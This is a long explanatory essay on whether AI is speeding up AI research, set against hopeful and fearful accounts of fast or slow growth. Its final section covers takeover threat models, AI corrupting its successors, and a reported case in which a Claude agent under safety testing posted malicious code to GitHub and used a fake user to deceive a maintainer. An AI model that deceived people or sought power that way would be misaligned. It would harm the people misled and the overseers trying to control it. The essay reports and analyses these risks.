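The clearest change inside Anthropic is how much code people produce. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

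The true gain might still be large. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output. In a simple version of this reasoning, coding is a third of a researcher's work and partly substitutes for the rest, so output rises by a factor of two, the cube root of eight. But if AI makes code so easy to produce that people write a lot of it for ideas that lead nowhere, the amount of code is much weaker evidence of higher output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

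Employees report even larger gains. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In October, staff used emoji reactions to vote in informal polls on the company's Slack, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats the Slack result as very loose evidence.

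People often misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers slower, and a 2026 survey by METR in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even an accurate measure of how much faster people work wouldn't measure how much faster their company progresses, since experiments still take time to run.

METR's interviews suggest that AI might nonetheless have raised the pace by making ideas quicker to test. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

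Anthropic also tested whether Claude can make research decisions. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 percent of comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

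These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more meaningful, since both models faced the same moments. That comparison still relies on a Claude judge, which might prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

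METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

If AI did cause most of it, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure at around ten. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

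1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only software sped up, it must have sped up 2.5 to 3 times for total progress to double.
2. Software progress depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally and only labor increased faster than before, the increase in labor must be the square of the increase in software progress. Cotra squares a slightly wider range, 2 to 3, and gets 4 to 9.
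3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. After several months at the higher pace, researchers would need perhaps ten times their normal speed to keep it up.

Suppose software and training compute each used to add one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds one, software has to add three for total progress to double from two units a year to four.

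Cotra compares the result to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. The extra time is worth more than giving every researcher nine assistants.

Her answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies her first two steps to the other values METR considers plausible, assuming software accounted for between half and two-thirds of past progress.

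| Overall pace compared with before | Software pace | Labor required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Anthropic's pace is uncertain by a factor of a little over two, but the figure for its researchers is uncertain by a factor of more than ten. Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold gain employees reported. The agreement adds little support, because the emoji polls are loose evidence and her own estimate could be far off in either direction.

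The second step also assumes that labor can partly replace experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing, tripling software progress would take about 26 times the labor rather than nine. If it were 0.5, no amount of labor could triple progress. So if software progress at Anthropic did triple, either a shortage of chips holds research back less than some economists fear or the company gave its researchers a lot more computing power.

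*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes much of the speedup to increased computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for research. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, a sensible company would also triple their supply of chips so that their extra ideas don't have to wait for compute. Those extra chips would let software progress triple with only three times the labor. In the model Tadepalli uses, labor gets 55 percent of the credit and compute 45 percent, which cuts AI's share of the overall acceleration from 80 percent to 44 percent.

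This argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives rather than from data. It also assumes that the company could get more chips without paying sharply more or taking them from uses that were nearly as valuable. Tadepalli calculates that AI would deserve credit for the full 80 percent if the cost of extra computing power rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Still, the objection points to a gap in Cotra's reasoning, since her figure of ten holds only if growth in research compute didn't speed up too.

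### How strong the loop is

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment appeared, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI was contributing enough to research to cause a self-sustaining acceleration. They multiplied three quantities, and a product above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself.

The first quantity is the return to research, the returns parameter r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they put at 6.5 using Epoch AI's index. The third is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. For the product of the three to exceed 1, this must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised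 its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported to check whether each point has raised research effort by that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents had little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to grow nearly 12-fold over the same range.

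The 9 percent estimate is on the high side in one respect, because it assumes that a gain in people's output raises all research effort, including experiments, by the same amount. But it is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The return on the most recent points could therefore be above 15 percent even if the average is not.

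In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is more skeptical. He uses the work of Cunningham and colleagues to conclude that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace and may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

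Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, a claim that METR's assessment has since weakened. The rest of his case is compatible with faster progress, because a self-improvement loop can speed up development considerably without being able to sustain itself.

Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5, where 1 is the threshold. Each unit of progress from outside inputs, such as new staff and chips, then improves AI enough to produce another half unit. That half unit produces a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. As long as outside inputs keep growing at their old rate, progress rises to twice the pace it would have without the loop and stays there. If the inputs stopped growing, progress would slow. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of strength k eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − k).

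| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 (Naam) | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues, at 9 percent per point) | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

The 9 percent estimate therefore implies roughly a doubled pace. Cotra's estimate fits too. If labor and experiments matter equally, a tenfold speed-up in labor raises research effort only about threefold. Over 16 points, that is about 7 percent per point, so the loop's strength is just under 0.5. Her figures are large, but they could be right without any self-sustaining acceleration.

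The rule can also be used to calculate the loop's strength from METR's estimate that the pace doubled. If the loop caused the whole increase, its strength is 0.5. If it caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without it would have been 1.2 times the old one, and its strength is 0.4. With Tadepalli's figure of 44 percent, the strength is about 0.2, close to the upper end of Naam's range. Cotra and Naam therefore disagree largely about how big the acceleration was and how much of it came from extra chips.

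All of these values are below 1, but they assume that the pace has settled. A loop takes time to reach its full effect, and a company in the first year of a self-sustaining acceleration would also pass through a doubled pace before reaching a tripled one. METR's assessment doesn't rule out such an acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports Cotra's warning that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't easily judge that finding.

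### Measurements that would show a self-sustaining acceleration

The most direct evidence would be a growth rate that kept rising while staff, chips and spending stayed the same. Leading companies are unlikely to hold these inputs fixed, so researchers have to estimate how much of the acceleration the inputs explain. To do that, they need to know how much computing power a company uses for experiments and for running AI researchers, and how fast each use is growing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research. They also ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which is needed to measure how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving.

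Some of this information would be easy to collect. A company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, chips are the constraint. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes collecting regular figures on how much of the research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of chips, which is the point Tadepalli disputes.

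How much a more capable model adds to research is also unknown. In METR's pilot experiment, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. If that speedup applied to all research effort, the gain would reach 15 percent per point only if Fable 5 scored less than about four points higher on the index. The task was narrow and scored automatically, so the true effect on research is probably smaller. Larger experiments of this kind, repeated with each new model, would show whether the gain per point is rising toward the threshold.

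Counts of discoveries could provide a check from outside the companies. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Discoveries are closer to what people want from research than benchmark scores are. But they are a less direct measure of the self-improvement loop, because their number can grow just from more people using the same models.

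### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters mostly expected less acceleration than METR found. In August 2025, METR asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. A doubling by October 2026 would be a large step toward an outcome that both groups thought unlikely, with more than two years to go. The pace could still level off before it triples, so a doubling wouldn't prove them wrong.

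Shorter-term forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. By March, Cotra was calling her forecast much too conservative.

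*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning quickly. A doubling time of four months is slightly longer than the post's three and a half, but well below the seven months to which it expected the trend to return. The post also guessed that AI would roughly double the pace of companies' research once time horizons reached about six months of work, which would happen in early 2028 on its faster trend. If METR is right, Anthropic reached that speedup more than a year earlier, with much less capable models.

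The best-known forecast of rapid acceleration is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which companies automate AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz thinks that a doubled pace in October 2026 is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, writing before METR's assessment, argued that the real world looked nothing like it. They are looking at different things. Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks have kept up with the scenario, while AI's contribution to open-ended research is much less impressive. Reaching a twofold speed-up on schedule is also little evidence about the later stages, which require the self-improvement loop to keep getting stronger.

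Jack Clark forecasts a better than 60 percent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, which can't be judged yet. METR's measurements of how fast the models improve don't test this forecast, because it is about how much people are involved. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

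Other forecasts of automation differ by years. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A simple model that Thomas Kwa published at METR in February 2026 predicted 99 percent automation in about 2032. Todd's method assumes that Claude's share, which rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months, will keep following the same curve, even though the remaining work includes the decisions about direction that are hardest for AI.

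## Hopes built on fast growth and hopes built on slow growth

Hopeful accounts of advanced AI make one claim about how fast AI will improve and another about how more capable AI will benefit people. The debate about recursive self-improvement is mostly about speed, so the second claim gets less scrutiny.

### Merged minds by 2045

Kurzweil's hope depends on accelerating growth. In his 2005 book, as Fortune (2026) summarizes it, he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and keep accelerating until people and computers essentially merged around 2045. His 2001 essay on accelerating returns also looked forward to immortal humans who exist as software, and to intelligence that spreads through the universe at the speed of light. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

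1. Computing power keeps growing faster than exponentially.
2. With enough of it, machines become far more intelligent than people.
3. People merge with those machines.
4. Human minds therefore become vastly more capable.

Kurzweil's growth law supports only the premise about computing power. In his account, people benefit from machine intelligence by merging with it, which would require connecting computers to living brains and probably years of testing on patients. Cheaper computing would speed up only part of that work. AI progress since 2005 has made human-level AI by 2029 look far more plausible, but it is little evidence for a merger by 2045.

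### A century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more careful case for fast progress. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think it would transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time, but he finds it equally implausible that so much intelligence would add very little.

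He then asks what limits progress when intelligence no longer does. Science can run short of other inputs, as AI research can run short of chips and data. Cells grow at a fixed speed, physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their theories, and laws and habits restrict what people can do.

Amodei thinks these limits still leave room for very fast progress in biology:

1. About one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field.
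2. Such discoveries depend mainly on talent.
3. Powerful AI would supply enough talent to make them at least ten times as often.
4. Biology would therefore make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

The argument depends most on the premise about talent. Amodei's evidence is that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This evidence is suggestive, but hindsight makes a successful idea look easier to find than it was, because people forget the ideas that looked just as promising and failed. Researchers who make one great discovery also tend to get more money and better laboratories for the next.

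Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very skeptical about a hundred years in one, because experiments involve a delay that AI can't remove, although many can run at once. If a treatment needs three successive year-long rounds of testing, it will take three years however intelligent the AI is, but a thousand treatments could be tested at the same time. So beyond some point, faster growth in AI would hardly bring any one cure sooner.

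Clinical trials might become shorter. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months. Drugs against aging would be harder to test because aging takes decades, and he thinks researchers would first need a reliable early sign that a treatment was working.

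Some of his forecasts go further than his own argument supports. He thinks AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and at that rate they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. A 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years. He also calls a doubling of the human lifespan, to 150, "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But as he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Slowing aging is a different problem, so the earlier trend is weak evidence that lifespan can double again.

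### The comfort of a smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that even an enormous change will feel manageable to those living through it, because people get used to each advance before the next one arrives. He describes an exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". For example, people were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wondered when it would write a beautiful novel.

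He is right that the path ahead looks steep from every point on an exponential curve, because each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined. But this shows only that no point on the curve is special. An exponential that doubles every week is just as smooth as one that doubles every 20 years. Over a 40-year career, a worker would see a fourfold increase if each doubling took 20 years, and about a trillionfold increase if each took one year. Whether people can adapt depends on how the doubling time compares with the time they need to retrain, raise children and change laws.

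Altman also departs from steady growth when he imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, and robots building more robots, chip factories and data centers. If the pace changed that much, people's success in adapting to ChatGPT would be weak evidence that they could adapt to what came next.

His hope also depends on developers solving the alignment problem, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one company or country. Those conditions would matter far more to a good outcome than smooth progress would. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

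AI could still become extraordinary without an explosion. In a blog introduction to Naam's skeptical essay, the economics writer Noah Smith writes that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. He doubts that the debate matters much in practice.

That is plausible if growth stays close to exponential. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2027 to 2040, it would rise about 1.6 million-fold. If it tripled in the first year, but the number of doublings then fell to half the first year's number in the second year, a third in the third and so on, it would rise only about 33-fold by 2040. The difference between exponential and incremental growth therefore matters even to people who don't expect an explosion.

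### Slow adoption as protection

The best-known hope based on slowness comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects on society to take decades, possibly lagging far behind the technology.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI brings benefits and risks when people use it, rather than when a laboratory develops it. Several stages lie between development and use, and each has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on the paper illustrate these stages with software: researchers develop language models, companies build code editors around them, individuals start making simple apps, and eventually software becomes extremely personalized. Better models don't make organizations restructure or legislatures act any faster, so people have time, and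 many opportunities, to influence the outcome.

This hope is compatible with any growth curve for AI capability. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that GPT-5, a disappointing model, won them supporters. They say a breakthrough shouldn't count against their view either, so the view should be judged by how people use AI.

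In 2025 they reported that almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. About 12 percent of American doctors in a 2024 survey asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Unreliable products are another obstacle to adoption. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

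Recursive self-improvement is the biggest threat to this account. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. He still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

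The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If so, some of the barriers look much weaker. A company run by AI agents would have no staff to retrain, and it could compete with older companies instead of waiting for them to change. But it would still need permits, buildings and customers, and a drug company would still have to wait for the results of its trials.

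### A year of solved mathematics problems

Mathematics in 2026 shows how fast progress can be when little besides thinking limits it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year.

This is good evidence against the view that greater intelligence adds little. It also fits Altman's forecast that 2026 would bring systems with novel insights. But a proof doesn't require a laboratory or patients, and this may be an advance only in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities.

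Even in mathematics, solving more problems doesn't automatically bring a matching benefit. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. If AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems will grow faster than mathematicians' understanding.

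Practical uses can also lag far behind discoveries. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) used a proof from an Anthropic model to overturn a standard assumption about how hard it is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the number of steps now grows as n^1.9992 instead of n². On a list of a billion numbers, that difference alone would save less than 2 percent of the steps, and a more complicated method could easily add more steps than it saved. The result is important to theorists but has little immediate practical value. Other results may be more useful, though some mathematics has gone unused for decades before anyone found an application.

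### What businesses report

Most companies had seen little benefit from AI by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

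Executives may be poor judges of what comes next. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. The survey also predates the most capable models of 2026, and its three-year window included a long period when AI agents could do very little.

Later reports are more mixed. In October, *CEOs say AI is helping their businesses be more productive* (Hale, 2026) reported that chief executives saw gains but lacked good ways to measure them. A month later, *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) reported that only 37 percent of companies see the gains in their profits. These surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether the benefits are growing.

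Organizations' slowness to change may explain the gap between workers and companies. A consultant quoted in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) says that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Some banks have held back because they might be liable if an agent bought something a customer didn't want. Data from the economist Torsten Slok show that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Even Anthropic's filing to go public lists organizations' "natural resistance to change" as an obstacle to its growth.

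These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but they don't refute the faster ones, because a delay is normal even for technologies that eventually change the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast also start only when AI reaches the level he describes.

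A better test is whether the delay gets shorter as AI improves. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from large organizations were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Large organizations are therefore adopting agents faster than the slowest accounts suggest, but wider use has not necessarily raised productivity yet.

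### Who gets the benefits

Estimates of how fast AI will improve can help predict when a cure might become possible, but not who will receive it. Amodei is much more confident that AI will invent treatments than that it will reduce inequality. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, but only with a huge effort by governments, charities and companies.

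Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20 percent a year. At that rate, and with a constant population, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would grow from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years. That would transform people's lives, but it would still be only a sixth of the current American level of about $75,000. He stresses that even that growth won't happen by default.

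How fast AI improves also doesn't determine what people use it for. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy or peace, since it could also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. Commercial uses can cancel each other out. Narayanan and Kapoor point to legal services, where competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many pages, their clients may be no better off.

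Some optimists expect AI to remove such obstacles. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers who expect advanced AI to eliminate the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. Institutions cause delays, but they also test drugs and decide who pays for them. Hopes that depend on wide access to AI's benefits also depend on institutions that can provide that access.

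Slow growth doesn't guarantee a fair outcome either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harms of normal technology to resemble those of earlier technologies, including inequality. Slow change gives governments time to respond, but they may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernize it have become obvious.

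## Fears built on fast growth and fears built on slow growth

Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Yudkowsky founded an institute to bring about the singularity sooner, and in 2001 he called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". He now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Both men still believed an intelligence explosion was possible, but they changed their minds about what the machines would do to people.

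### Good's condition

Good's promise of a last invention depended on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it, but his argument for an intelligence explosion gives no reason to expect docility. The machine's successors would also have to be docile. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of staying as docile as the one before, docility would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten generations and a 37 percent chance of lasting 100.

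Some researchers still rely on something like Good's condition. In a November 2026 interview, Christiano said that no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These researchers hope that AI systems will find a way to do this during the intelligence explosion. That could work if the systems are trustworthy when they do the research, but people would need a way to check the answer.

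Even a perfectly docile machine could be dangerous, because it would obey whoever controlled it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, lists a takeover by people who control superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI. It also warns of new weapons, such as drone swarms. Solving the control problem would not by itself prevent either danger.

### A lead that grows with speed

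Bostrom's argument for catastrophe adds claims about power and goals to his claim about a short takeoff:

1. AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, days or months.
2. In so short a time, one project gets far ahead of all the others.
3. Its lead becomes a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world.
4. A highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and most goals give it a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.
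5. Unless people take strong precautions, such a system ends human life or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Claims about how far one project could get ahead depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose two companies follow the same growth curve six months apart, starting from a level of 100 and growing at first by 10 a year. The table shows how far ahead the leader is.

| Growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
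|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exponential | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 10% | 50% | 500% |

Under hyperbolic growth, a six-month lead becomes an enormous advantage. This is why Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely when a rival is only a few months behind. Growth with a constant doubling time can also produce a large advantage if the doubling time is short enough. If capability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes one system 64 times as capable as the other. If it doubles every two years, the same lead makes the system only 19 percent more capable.

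A lead in capability may not become a lead in power, which also depends on factories, armies and access to other people's computers. Rivals might also steal the leading system. Christiano thinks AI companies' security is too weak to prevent this, and that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Theft would make it harder for one project to dominate, but also harder for a company to slow down after noticing its models had become dangerous, since the thief could carry on.

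### Less time to notice and correct mistakes

Ord also worries that AI capabilities would outpace safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Suppose a company needs three months to test a model thoroughly for dangerous behavior. If it builds one model a year, it can use the results to change the next one, but if it builds one a month, it will have built three more by the time the first results arrive. AI could speed up the tests too, but it wouldn't enable a legislature to debate a hundred times as fast.

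Ord also worries that larger jumps between models would prevent society from learning from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. This risk depends more on the size of each jump than on progress per year. If a company improved its models ten times as fast but also released ten times as many, the jumps would stay the same size. People would still have less time to study each model, so keeping the jumps small would only partly solve the problem.

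An AI with the wrong goals might also deliberately corrupt all of its successors. That could happen whether progress was fast or slow, as long as AI did the work and people couldn't check it. Current systems already deceive people to complete tasks. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's account of a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then used a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that its request was reasonable. This is evidence that training can produce deception, but cheating to finish an assigned task is much less ambitious than secretly shaping future generations of AI.

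### How far Yudkowsky and Soares need an explosion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the best-known case for near-certain extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main steps, condensed from a summary quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, are:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and people will eventually build it unless they stop trying.
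2. Developers grow AI through training and don't know how to give it the values they want.
3. A superintelligence will therefore have goals that conflict with human welfare.
4. Nearly any such goal gives it a reason to seek power and remove threats, including people.
5. Humanity gets only one chance, because the first failure would be fatal.
6. Building superintelligence with anything like current methods would therefore kill everyone.

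None of these steps depends on a particular growth curve. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call a rapid explosion "decently likely" but write that takeoff speed "doesn't affect the outcome". Their argument requires only that AI keeps improving at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people.

Speed does affect how soon they think people must act. They point out that the human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and evolved in small steps, yet only humans have gone to the moon. If AI has a similar threshold, gradual improvement could suddenly have much larger effects, and nobody knows where that threshold is. But human evolution is only one example, and AI learned language and science from people, so its thresholds may be quite different, or it may have already passed them.

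*The Problem* (2025), a shorter introduction by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky and Soares, also leaves the growth curve out of its key points. It does predict that human-level AI will lead quickly to superintelligence, and cites as evidence the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one.

The critic Clara Collier thinks the book's conclusion depends on speed much more than Yudkowsky and Soares admit. In her September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, she argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will get more than one chance and could learn from the failures of weaker systems. In her view, the premise that people get only one chance rests on an unstated assumption that the final system will be so different from earlier ones that studying them teaches little.

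Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that people with rockets still get only one chance to deflect an asteroid they discover late. Their earlier work is relevant, but they couldn't undo a failure. Similarly, stopping a weak AI that tries to take over might teach developers something, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

Collier then conceded in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been inaccurate. She still held that the book's argument depends on some radical discontinuity, because it claims that every current plan must fail, not just that it might. She also doubted that there is a single level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. Many systems might outperform human experts and still fail to take over, for example because their plans for biological weapons or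 factories required slow experiments.

A failed takeover by a weaker system could improve the odds of preventing a stronger system's takeover, even though the two attempts would differ. Suppose today's methods contain a fatal flaw, and each weaker generation gives developers a 30 percent chance of finding and fixing it. The flaw has a 70 percent chance of surviving one generation, but less than a 3 percent chance of surviving ten. If the chance of a fix is only 1 percent per generation, the flaw has about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten.

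Takeoff speed matters little if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but a great deal if developers can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that AI is seriously dangerous without assuming an intelligence explosion. To argue that disaster is nearly certain, they must show either that a sudden change would make earlier lessons useless or that alignment is too hard to solve even with many such lessons.

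### Christiano's three-year warning

Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be gradual, is now among the most alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

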